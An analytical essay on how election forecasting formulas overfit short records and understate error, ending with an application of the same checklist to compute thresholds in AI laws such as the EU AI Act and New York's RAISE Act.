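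Abramowitz did reasonably well in 2004. In late July, he predicted 53.7 per cent for George W. Bush, who got 51.4 per cent on the count at the time. His error of 2.3 points was only slightly larger than the 1.9-point average error of national polls taken in the last four days of the campaign (Abramowitz 2004, *The Time-for-Change Model and the 2004 Presidential Election*).

Four years later Campbell had by far his worst result. In early September 2008 the trial-heat formula predicted 52.7 per cent for John McCain. He got 46.3, a miss of 6.4 points, more than three times the formula's standard error of 1.79. Campbell blames the financial crisis that broke a few days after the forecast, and the timing supports him. Gallup had McCain 4 points ahead in mid-September and 7 points behind by early October. Faulty data explain much less of the miss. The government first reported second-quarter growth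 of 3.3 per cent and later revised it to 1.3, but putting the lower number into the formula reduces the forecast by only 0.6 points.

Campbell then excluded 2008 from the data for his 2012 formula, arguing that it was not a normal election. His adjusted R-squared, a version of the measure that allows for the number of variables, is 0.90 without 2008 and 0.81 with it. He also gives the average error of his real forecasts as 2.4 points "setting aside 2008", but including that year raises it to about 3.2.

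### Silver's review

In March 2012, Nate Silver collected 58 forecasts that economists and political scientists had published before the five elections from 1992 to 2008, and compared them with the results. If the forecasters' 95 per cent intervals had been right, about 3 of the 58 results should have fallen outside them, but 18 did. The typical error was about twice what the forecasters had claimed.

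Doubling the standard error matters a great deal because the presidential vote varies so little. If a forecaster claims a standard error of 2 points and the true figure is 4, a range of two standard errors either way around a forecast of 50 per cent runs from 42 to 58 instead of 46 to 54, which excludes only landslides. Campbell counted 34 elections from 1868 to 2004, and the winner took 57 per cent or less in 24 of them.

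Silver was harshest about formulas that used no polls, writing that they "have had almost no predictive power at all" (quoted in Political Wire's *Nate Silver, Then and Now*, 2017). Angry Bear's *Silver vs Academic Election Forecasters* reports that when Silver fitted a line relating the results to these forecasts, R-squared was 0.0371, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. Forecasters had claimed that some of the same formulas explained as much as 90 per cent of the variation in results.

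Silver's finding about the intervals deserves more confidence than his finding about the R-squared. The 58 forecasts cover only five elections, and forecasts of the same election tend to miss together, as they did in 2000, so he had far less than 58 independent pieces of evidence. That weakens both findings, but it weakens the R-squared more, because a single odd election can change a correlation a lot when there are only five distinct results. The forecasters chose the intervals themselves and promised that misses would be rare, so even a few misses count against them.

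### The replies

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jacob Montgomery had already answered an earlier version of the charge. In November 2011 Silver published his own fundamentals formula, which used presidential approval, economic growth and an estimate of how extreme the challenger was. He had also criticised Hibbs's model for performing poorly on elections after 1988. In *Forecasting 2012*, Nyhan and Montgomery fitted both formulas to the elections from 1952 to 1988, used them to predict the next five, and found that Hibbs's was generally closer.

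Nyhan and Montgomery then compared Silver's formula with six well-known academic ones. The average errors ranged from 1.7 to 3.4 points. Silver's formula was the least accurate, and a weighted combination of forecasts was the most accurate. They cautioned that they had used the latest version of each academic formula, and that some forecasters may have revised theirs in response to the elections in the test. Even without that problem, beating Silver's formula would not show much skill, because guessing a tie in every election from 1992 to 2008 would have missed by 2.7 points on average, well within the range of errors they found.

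Jonathan Bernstein, another political scientist, argued that Silver had let bad models count against good ones. In *Fun With Forecast Models* (Plain Blog About Politics, 2012), he averaged whichever forecasts were available from the three models that had done best: those of Abramowitz, Hibbs, and the team of Christopher Wlezien and Robert Erikson. The table compares his averages with the vote share that the president's party received, and also shows the error from guessing a tie.

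| Election | Average forecast | Result | Error | Error of guessing 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 1996 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 2004 | 52.9 | 51.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2008 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The average error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the guess. A line through these five data points has an R-squared of about 0.87, compared with Silver's 0.04 for the models without polls. Part of the difference comes from polls, which Wlezien and Erikson use directly and Abramowitz uses through approval ratings. The rest may come from selection, since Bernstein admitted that he chose the three after seeing who had done well. All five averages were also too high for the governing party.

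Dickinson (2012), in *Dickinson and Silver Take Two*, objected that some of the academic models perform quite well. Silver replied in the comments that some people beat the casino at roulette on any given evening, and that one should expect a mixture of good and bad results if nobody had any skill. Yet he also thought that a well-built fundamentals model could explain about half of the variation in election results.

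Dickinson also argued that academics are trying to explain elections, so a missed forecast is useful because it shows where the theory went wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't help a campaign manager decide whether to spend money based on a forecast. His argument about openness was stronger. The academics published their formulas in full, so Silver, Greene and anyone else could find the faults in them, whereas Silver had not yet published all of his main forecasting model.

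Campbell's 2008 reply to earlier critics is the most careful because he proposed a standard for accuracy. Since 1948, guessing either a tie or the governing party's average share had missed by 4.5 points on average. Polls taken around Labor Day, in early September, had missed by 4.0 and polls on the eve of the election by 2.3. He suggested calling a forecast quite accurate if it missed by less than 2.3 points and quite inaccurate if it missed by more than 4.5. Campbell was the field's leading defender, yet he counted five of the eight forecasts in 2000 and three of the nine in 2004 as quite inaccurate, so nearly half missed by more than an uninformed guess does on average.

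Nyhan and Montgomery, Bernstein and Campbell all argue correctly that some forecasts came close, but none of these replies justifies the error margins. A forecaster whose 95 per cent intervals contain the result only 69 per cent of the time has misled people, even if the average miss is modest. Five elections were too few, however, to show that the models had no predictive power. The best formulas may well have had some skill, but they were hard to identify beforehand, as the next election showed.

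### The elections since

Hibbs's model had won the comparison with Silver's and was among Bernstein's best three. In October 2012 it predicted 46.6 per cent for Obama. He got about 51.8, so the forecast was 5.2 points too low. Hibbs, writing before the count was complete, used a figure of 51.5 and described the miss as about two standard errors. A miss that large should happen roughly once in 20 elections, but this one came in the sixth election after those he first used.

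He argued that immigration and reproductive rights had helped Obama overcome a weak economy. He expected Congress to settle immigration soon and thought, with less confidence, that the Supreme Court might settle abortion by affirming *Roe v. Wade*. Congress did not settle immigration, and the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. It is easy to find an explanation that fits one election after the event, and his was a poor guide to what happened next.

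Holbrook also predicted that Obama would lose, with 47.9 per cent. Campbell had the best results of the group, with 52.0 per cent from the trial-heat formula and 51.3 from a newer version that allowed for the bounce candidates get from their party conventions. He credited part of this accuracy to luck. He had said beforehand that he preferred the newer version, but as with Abramowitz's polarization term, the revision was no more accurate than the original.

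Averaging the models would have been safer than picking any one formula in advance. *Averaging the fundamentals models* (Freethought Blogs, 2012) reports a simple average of 50.2 per cent and a weighted average of 50.3 per cent, both of which missed the result by about one and a half percentage points.

Forecasters often count 2016 as a success for fundamentals models, and in one sense it was, because the models predicted a close contest while most journalists expected Hillary Clinton to win comfortably. The model in Abramowitz (2016) made Donald Trump a slight favourite, though Abramowitz doubted the forecast because Trump was such an unusual candidate. Silver, who had dismissed the fundamentals five years earlier, criticised reporters for ignoring them.

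Clinton won the 2016 popular vote by about two points, so the Time for Change formula had picked the wrong winner of the vote it was built to predict, even though its pick became president. Campbell had fairly insisted in 2000 that the popular vote was the only proper test, and this forecast failed it. Before the election, the formula had an adjusted R-squared of 0.90 over 17 elections, according to Political Science Now's *Will Time for Change Mean Time for Trump?* (2016). Brookings' *What do the models say about who will win in November* found no consensus among forecasters on who would win, and noted that formulas with some measure of public opinion had the better record.

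Graefe's average of five fundamentals models missed by 3.2 points over the four elections from 2004 to 2016. Guessing a tie each time would have missed by about 2.0. This comparison is harsh on the models, because all four elections were fairly close, and guessing a tie would have done terribly in the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984. But forecasters fitted their formulas to data that included those landslides. In the elections they had to predict in advance, knowing the state of the economy often did not improve their forecasts.

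The pandemic then pushed the economic variables far outside their historical range. US output fell at an annual rate of more than 30 per cent in the second quarter of 2020. In Abramowitz's 2012 equation, a fall of 30 per cent takes 16 points off the president's vote, leaving Trump with about 35 per cent before counting his approval rating. He got nearly 48 per cent. Abramowitz had anticipated the problem and removed the economy from his formula before the election. He wrote afterwards for the Center for Politics that many voters had not held Trump responsible for a downturn that governments had deliberately caused to control the virus, and that some formulas with standard economic measures had large errors.

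The magazine Significance scored five forecasts of the 2020 presidential election and found that most had overestimated Joe Biden's lead. Helmut Norpoth's Primary Model, which relies on the votes candidates receive in the primaries, predicted that Biden would lose. In January 2012, the same model had predicted Obama's win with almost 90 per cent certainty, and Norpoth had presented it as the earliest and most confident forecast of the year. Peter Enns and Julius Lagodny did much better than Norpoth in 2020 using approval ratings and economic data for each state, and predicted every state correctly except Georgia.

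In 2024 forecasters had to deal with a president who withdrew from the race in July. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (Mongrain and Stegmaier, 2024) lists 12 presidential forecasts made with methods ranging from regression to betting markets. Six of the regression models gave a national vote figure for Kamala Harris, and the table shows these alongside the forecasts of Fair and Abramowitz. Harris received 49.2 per cent, according to ECU's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*.

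| Model | Forecast for Harris | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lockerbie, economic expectations | 49.1 | −0.1 |
| Fair, vote equation | 49.5 | +0.3 |
| Enns and colleagues, state approval and economy | 49.7 | +0.5 |
| *Guessing a tie* | *50.0* | *+0.8* |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck, political economy | 48.1 | −1.1 |
| DeSart, long-range state-level | 50.7 | +1.5 |
| Algara and colleagues, approval and party brands | 47.2 | −2.0 |
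| Abramowitz, Time for Change | 51.3 | +2.1 |
| Saeki, partisan-bounded economic | 52.4 | +3.2 |

By Campbell's standard, seven of these eight forecasts were quite accurate, and five correctly had Trump ahead in the popular vote. But only three came closer to the result than a guess of a tie would have. Lockerbie, whose university announced that he had "nailed it again", had a forecast in Campbell's bottom category in 2004. So did Fair, who had missed by only half a point in 2000 but whose 1992 forecast was the worst of the vote-share forecasts Greene examined. Betting markets were no better in 2024. The forecast from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade on election results, missed by more than 5 points.

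Forecasters had become more modest by then. Abramowitz (2024), in *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election with Slight Edge*, warned that Harris's predicted margin was much smaller than the formula's standard error, and that a Trump victory would not be shocking. He still reported that the formula explained 86 per cent of the variation in the popular vote. That figure covers the 18 elections from 1948 to 2016 but not 2020, just as Campbell's formula had left out 2008. Each omission is defensible, since an election held during a financial crisis or a pandemic is poor evidence of how voters respond to ordinary growth. But a standard error calculated without those elections applies only when nothing extraordinary happens, and in August nobody knows whether that will be true of the coming election.

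## Why does a short formula fitted to a short record mislead?

Election forecasters mostly reported close fits to the past, then made errors about twice as large as they had claimed. A short record is easy to fit closely, even with variables that have nothing to do with the vote.

After the 2016 election, Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, told his students that he had a formula that matched the popular vote exactly in all ten elections from 1980 to 2016. Its inputs were the election-day temperatures in nine cities in small states, including Bozeman, Montana, and Broken Bow, Nebraska, which he had picked because he liked their names. Some students began inventing theories about how weather affects elections. Smith explains in Mind Matters' *Election Models* that a formula with nine variables has ten coefficients, including the constant, and ten adjustable numbers can match practically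 any ten results. Nine columns of random numbers worked just as well. When Smith applied the weather formula to 1940, it gave Franklin Roosevelt minus 11 per cent of the vote, compared with the 55 per cent he actually received.

Most election forecasters use far fewer variables than that, so Smith's second formula is closer to what they do. It used temperatures in only five cities. To find it, he took the daily high and low in 25 cities, which made 50 variables, and had a computer try all 2,118,760 ways of choosing five. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the results from 1980 to 2016, but it did terribly on the ten elections before 1980.

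### Hidden search

Researchers usually call a relation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. That standard makes sense for a single test, but if a forecaster tests 20 variables that are unrelated to the outcome, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With 100 variables, it is over 99 per cent. These figures assume that the tests are independent. Overlapping variables, such as several measures of economic growth, would lower the chance somewhat, but a reader who sees only the winning variable cannot calculate it.

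Election forecasters have many variables to choose from. Growth can be measured as output or disposable income, in total or per person, over one quarter or a whole term, and approval ratings come out every month. Suppose a forecaster has 15 elections and 25 candidate variables, none of which has any predictive value. If the forecaster picks two variables in advance, the chance that they explain at least half of the variation in results is only 1.6 per cent. But 25 variables make 300 pairs, so on average nearly five pairs will do that well by chance. A forecaster who publishes the best pair will have a formula with a respectable R-squared that can't predict future elections.

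A short formula can still overfit if its variables were chosen by searching for the best fit to the data. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, quantifies this effect using degrees of freedom, which measure how much a fitting procedure can adapt to the data. If the variables are fixed in advance, the degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients. In a simulation with 20 cases and 10 candidate variables, a computer searched for the best-fitting combination, with a penalty for each variable included. When the search kept slightly fewer than three variables on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom.

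The expected gap between a formula's squared error on old data and on new data is proportional to its degrees of freedom. In Tibshirani's simulation, that gap was therefore about three times what a reader would infer from counting the variables. In another of his examples, with 100 candidate variables and no real pattern to find, the search alone could add nearly 50 degrees of freedom. But the lasso, which shrinks coefficients towards zero while it selects variables, adds none on average beyond the number of variables it selects, because the shrinkage offsets the search. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit an election formula, has no shrinkage to offset the search.

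A search for a formula can also take decades, with one revision after each bad forecast. Brookings' *Forecasting the Presidential Election* (1996) describes the revisions that followed the failed forecasts of 1992. Michael Lewis-Beck, working with Charles Tien, dropped two variables from the failed formula, tested several measures of economic expectations, and added an index of which party voters trusted to deliver peace and prosperity. Ray Fair thoroughly rebuilt his equation, which then fitted all 20 elections from 1916 to 1992 quite well. Using the economic figures expected for autumn 1996, it gave Bill Clinton 49.5 per cent in that year's election. He got 54.7. It is sensible to revise a formula after a mistake, but its fit to 1992 is then no evidence that it can predict, because its author adjusted it to fit that year.

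Forecasters can also adjust how they measure a variable. Helmut Norpoth's formula uses the results of primary elections. According to Mind Matters, it counts all the primaries before 1952, only New Hampshire from 1952 to 2004, and New Hampshire and South Carolina after that. There may be a good reason for each switch, but each also gives the forecaster another chance to fit the formula to past results.

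The historian Allan Lichtman's Keys to the White House have even more room for adjustment. They are 13 true-or-false statements, and Lichtman predicts that the governing party will lose if six or more are false. He said in 2024 that the keys don't change, but Mind Matters' *P-Hacking* (2024) points out that the 1981 version had only 12. He has since dropped one, added two and replaced the test in another. Several keys also depend on opinion, such as whether a candidate is charismatic. In 2024 Lichtman counted four false keys and predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost. Changing his answer on any two of three debatable keys would have reversed the prediction.

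### Why leave-one-out tests don't catch it

Forecasters often support a formula with a leave-one-out test. They remove one election, recalculate the coefficients from the others, predict the missing result, and repeat this for every election. The test detects a formula with too many coefficients, but not an unreported search for variables that fit, because the forecaster chose the variables while looking at all the elections, including the one left out.

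Fox and Monette (2026), in *Cross-validating model selection*, call this kind of test "intrinsically misleading" and demonstrate the problem with random numbers. They generated 1,000 cases and 100 useless variables, and a standard procedure for choosing the best variables kept 15. The best possible forecast ignores all the variables and has a true squared error of 1. When they removed a tenth of the cases at a time and recalculated only the coefficients, the estimated error was 0.96, so the formula appeared slightly better than was possible. When they also repeated the choice of variables each time, the estimate rose to 1.07, which correctly showed that the formula was worse than using none of the variables.

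That difference is small because chance has little effect on a formula fitted to 1,000 cases. Cancer researchers had far fewer cases and far more variables. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined claims that a few genes could identify a type of tumour almost perfectly. One data set had 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. A rule using three genes had a leave-one-out error of zero, but the error was about 5 per cent when they repeated the gene selection as part of the test. For a set of 62 colon samples, the error rose from 6.5 per cent to about 15. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* reports that they also found a rule that still achieved zero error after the labels saying which sample was which were scrambled.

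The bias can also be negligible. Fox and Monette repeated their comparison on real data about whether 753 married women had jobs. The procedure chose the same five of seven variables every time, and the estimated error was about 33 per cent in both tests. Hidden search is therefore most dangerous when there are many candidate variables and few cases, as in election forecasting.

Holding back some cases to test the formula at the end is safer, but only if the forecaster uses them once. Smith (2019), in *The Paradox of Big Data*, ran 10,000 simulations in which a computer picked the best of 100 useless variables and then tested it on fresh cases. The chosen variable passed the second test 530 times, about as often as expected by chance at a 5 per cent significance level. A researcher who tries another variable after every failure will eventually find one that passes both tests.

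Smith also tried mixing real variables with useless ones. With only five real variables as candidates, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.66 on the original 100 cases and 0.61 on new ones. Adding 95 useless candidates raised the correlation to 0.78 on the original cases but lowered it to 0.48 on new ones.

### Understated error

Even without any search, a short record makes a forecast less certain than its standard error suggests. A new result will scatter around the true line by roughly the standard error, but the fitted line is itself slightly wrong because it comes from only a few elections. The usual formula for a 95 per cent prediction interval allows for both:

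Forecast ± t × s × √(1 + h)

Here s is the standard error and h is the leverage, which measures how unusual the new election's inputs are compared with past ones. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is larger when there are fewer data. With hundreds of elections, t would be about 1.96 and h close to zero, which gives the usual range of about two standard errors either way.

With 15 elections and three variables, the formula has four coefficients. That leaves 15 − 4 = 11 degrees of freedom for estimating the error, and t is 2.201. The average leverage of the past elections is the number of coefficients divided by the number of elections, 4/15. The interval is then:

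2.201 × √(1 + 4/15) = 2.48 standard errors either way

For a standard error of 2 points, the margin is 5.0 points instead of 3.9.

Leverage can be much higher in an unusual year. With one variable, leverage is 1/n plus the squared distance of the new input from the past average, divided by the sum of those squared distances for the n past elections. Suppose growth in 15 past elections averaged 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the standard error is again 2 points. If output then falls at an annual rate of 30 per cent, as it did in spring 2020, the leverage is about 12.5 and the margin is 16 points either way. Even this margin is optimistic, because it assumes that the straight line continues that far.

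In ordinary years, with average leverage, this correction makes the typical error only about 13 per cent larger than the standard error, which is too little to explain errors twice as large as forecasters claimed. Some forecasters might also have used the typical size of their past misses without allowing for the four coefficients they had fitted, which would understate the standard error by about 15 per cent. Together the two mistakes would make the true error about 1.3 times the claimed one, so most of the excess must come from elsewhere.

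Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, name three sources of uncertainty that election forecasters generally overlooked. The first is error in the coefficients, as above. The second is the choice of formula, since a forecaster could reasonably have picked other variables. The third is the step from the national vote to the electoral college, which matters for predicting who becomes president but not for predicting vote shares. They built a state-by-state model that allowed for all three and applied it to the elections from 1952 to 2012. They found that, with variables of typical predictive power, a 95 per cent interval should extend about 7 points either side of the predicted vote share nationally and 10 points in a single state.

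So a forecast of 50 per cent would mean anything from 43 to 57, which rules out little except landslides. The choice of formula probably accounts for much of the extra width, since Abramowitz's and Holbrook's forecasts in 2000 differed by 7 points. In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) also acknowledge that the forecast they built for The Economist was sensitive to which fundamentals they included.

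A forecaster who understates the error will also be too sure of the winner. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) consider a forecast that gives Joe Biden 54 per cent of the vote, and assume he needed 51.7 per cent to win the electoral college. If the standard deviation of the forecast is 2 points, his chance of winning is about 87 per cent. At 3 points it is about 77 per cent, and the same calculation gives 72 per cent at 4 points.

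### A changed relation

The methods so far all assume that future elections will work like past ones. Campbell (2014), in *Issues in Presidential Election Forecasting*, argues that US elections had changed. The standard deviation of the two-party vote was 6.8 points across the ten elections from 1948 to 1984, but only 3.1 across the seven from 1988 to 2012. Campbell attributes the change to polarization and a more even balance between the parties. When fewer voters are willing to switch sides, a good economy or an unpopular president moves fewer votes, so coefficients fitted mostly to older elections are too large.

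Suppose the effect of conditions on votes has shrunk in the same proportion, to 3.1/6.8 of its former size, or a little under half. A record that would once have given the governing party 58 per cent of the vote, 6 points above its average of 52, would now give it about 55. A formula that fitted the older elections perfectly would be off by about 3 points.

The obvious repair is to let each coefficient depend on polarization, but Campbell points out that this needs more terms than so few elections can support. Alan Abramowitz tried a simple version in 2012, and it did no better than his original formula. Even the narrowing of the vote's range is hard to confirm. The variance of the vote in the ten older elections was about 4.8 times that in the seven newer ones, but with samples this small, a standard test requires a ratio of about 5.5 to rule out chance at the 5 per cent level. Campbell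 says he is assuming that the narrower range isn't a fluke.

Later research supports his argument. Ellis and Ura (2025), in *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020*, found that growth affects the vote less when polarization is higher. Their record contains only 18 elections, and polarization rose along with much else over those decades, so national data can't easily isolate its effect. Comparing states is more informative. ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting* (2024) summarizes a study by Robert Embree, who found that a state's economic growth still affects its presidential vote, but less in more polarized states.

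*Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era* (Schaffner and Soler, 2025) analyses individual voters' responses to large surveys from 2020 and 2024. In 2024, independents who could not cover a $400 emergency were about 4 points less likely to support Harris, the incumbent party's candidate. Most supporters of a party stayed loyal unless they had a setback such as a pay cut or job loss. Only 8 per cent of likely voters were true independents.

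Schaffner and Soler call economic conditions a reliable predictor of the vote because three models that used them came close in 2024. This is weak evidence, because guessing a tie would have come close that year too. Campbell had already noticed that close elections make bad formulas look good. A formula that is mostly noise tends to forecast results near the long-run average, so it looks accurate whenever the actual result is also near the average. A good formula fitted to the older, more lopsided elections will look worse than it is.

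### Too few new cases

Forecasters are slow to discover these faults because presidential elections happen only every four years. Gelman and colleagues point out that an event with a 1-in-20 chance should occur about once in 80 years of presidential elections, and conclude that even ten elections are far too few to check a 95 per cent interval. Forecasting every state doesn't turn ten elections into 500 independent tests, because the errors in different states tend to go in the same direction.

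A bad formula can therefore go undetected for a long time. Suppose a forecaster's 95 per cent intervals contain the result only 69 per cent of the time, the rate among the forecasts Nate Silver collected. The chance that they contain the results of all of the next five elections is 0.69⁵, or 16 per cent, so about one such forecaster in six would have a perfect record after 20 years. A single miss would be only weak evidence of a bad formula, because this forecaster has a 35 per cent chance of exactly one miss in five elections, while a forecaster with accurate intervals has a 20 per cent chance.

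Records of picking the winner contain even less information. Gelman and colleagues note that landslides such as 1964, 1972 and 1984 were easy to call, while 1960, 1968 and 2000 were so close that a correct call deserves no more credit than correctly guessing a coin toss. Lichtman's supporters credit him with nine of the ten winners from 1984 to 2020, but Mind Matters points out that the polls did equally well. When many people make forecasts, somebody will do well by chance. If 32 people tossed coins to predict five elections, on average one of them would get all five right.

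Revising a formula makes the shortage of evidence worse, because the new version has no record of its own. So Campbell gives more credit to a fairly accurate formula that has stayed the same over several elections than to one that its author keeps revising.

### Does parsimony solve the problem?

Many forecasters would say that the way to avoid overfitting is to keep formulas short. Campbell considers simplicity one sign of a credible model. *The Political Economy Model Presidential Forecast for 2024*, by Lewis-Beck and Tien, predicts the vote from only two variables, the president's popularity and economic growth. Both come from a standard theory of why people vote as they do.

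Using fewer variables reduces the error that comes from estimating too many coefficients. With 15 elections and average leverage, the 95 per cent prediction interval is 3.3 standard errors either way for a formula with nine variables, 2.5 for three variables and 2.3 for one. Smith's nine-city formula would not have fooled anyone who insisted on at most two variables. But most of the benefit comes from cutting the formula to about three variables.

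A short formula gives this protection only if its author chose the variables before looking at the results, or counted the search for variables as part of the fitting. Theory helps by ruling out irrelevant variables, such as the temperature in Bozeman, but it doesn't settle which measure of growth to use or over what period. Lewis-Beck's formulas used other variables in 1992 and 1996.

Keeping a formula short doesn't protect it against a change in the relation it describes, and can make such a change harder to notice. An election formula containing only economic growth and approval has no term for polarization, so any change in how voters respond shows up as unexplained error. A short formula also has no more elections to test it on than a long one.

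### A checklist

The same four weaknesses can affect any indicator based on a short record. They can occur separately, so a good answer to one of the questions below doesn't settle the others. Outsiders can often answer the last question from public records, but usually only the author can answer the first.

| Weakness | What to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden search | How many variables, periods and forms did the author try, and did the author choose among them before or after seeing the outcomes? |
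| Understated error | Does the stated margin allow for uncertain coefficients, for other formulas that were equally reasonable, and for inputs outside the past range? |
| Changed relation | Has anything happened since the past cases that would make the outcome respond differently to the same inputs? |
| Too few new cases | How many new cases has the formula faced without revision, and would a bad formula probably have failed by now? |

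## Do compute thresholds share these weaknesses?

A compute threshold is simpler than any election formula because it has one variable and no coefficients. Election forecasters had a dozen or so results to fit, but lawmakers choosing a compute threshold had no AI catastrophes to fit. A threshold therefore can't overfit past harms, so it avoids one of the main faults of the election formulas. The other weaknesses on the checklist still apply, and a change in the relation between indicator and outcome is a more serious problem for compute than it was for elections.

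### The laws and their numbers

The first compute threshold to take legal effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The governor of California had already vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 state bill that also contained a threshold.

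California later enacted SB 53. It has applied since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027. New York's RAISE Act is also due to start in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but sets more requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

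The EU's threshold is ten times lower and its rules are stricter. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
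| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with a revenue test | Transparency | In force since January 2026 |
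| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with a revenue test for some duties | Publish reports on models, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the aim was "to capture the most advanced models" and puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. That aim is a reason to place the threshold near the leading models of the day, but it isn't connected to any particular harm.

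Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that none of the policies with compute thresholds justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller number. In the data behind Kumar and Manning (2025), *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the largest training run of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European threshold of 10²⁵ was a fifth of that, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ was twice that. In mid-2024, Hooker found that the EU's rule would affect only a handful of models and that no model then in use met the American criterion. This suggests that lawmakers chose the American number as a precaution against future models.

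The EU can correct its compute threshold in two ways. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without passing a new one. Article 51 requires it to do so when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

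The Commission has been slow to change the threshold. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, the copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

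### No harms to overfit

Hidden search and overfitting are minor problems for compute thresholds. Nobody chose 10²⁵ FLOP because it had separated harmful models from harmless ones, and people favour compute for its practical advantages, not because it had the best record of twenty candidate indicators.

The drawback of compute thresholds is that no one has had to check them against evidence about harm. They rest on the assumption that more compute brings more capability and that more capability brings more risk. The Institute for Law and AI's article explains that a model's error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, but its practical abilities are harder to predict. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Extrapolating from the smaller versions would not have predicted that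 jump.

Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement by giving no credit for getting closer to the right answer. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often what matters. This seems right for many harms, since a cyberattack that nearly succeeds does much less damage than one that succeeds.

The evidence also comes from only a few generations of large models. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and only 2 exceeded 10²⁶. Federal officials had chosen the 10²⁶ threshold before any released model reached it, so they were extrapolating beyond their data, much like an election forecaster applying a formula from ordinary years to 2020, when output collapsed.

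### A threshold without a margin of error

Some of the uncertainty in compute thresholds comes from how compute is counted. Estimates of training compute usually include only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Under EU law, the total covers all compute intended to improve the model before release, including later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ for the other steps. The usual estimate would put the model below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its total under EU law would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

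A larger uncertainty is how much capability a developer gets for a given amount of compute. Hooker points out that Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, more and more large models scored below the best small one. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because a small model trained on a vast amount of text can use as many operations as a large model trained on little. Aya 23 is also about two years newer than BLOOM, so progress over time explains much of its advantage.

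Even among models of the same date, developers may differ in how efficiently they use compute. If they vary by a factor of three either way, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, could be as capable as an average model trained with anything from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU would then impose its heaviest duties on some models in that range and not on others that are just as capable.

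### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites estimates that, for both image classifiers and language models, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The table rounds this up to threefold a year and shows how much compute would match the capability of a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

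| Years later | Doubling every nine months | Threefold gain each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

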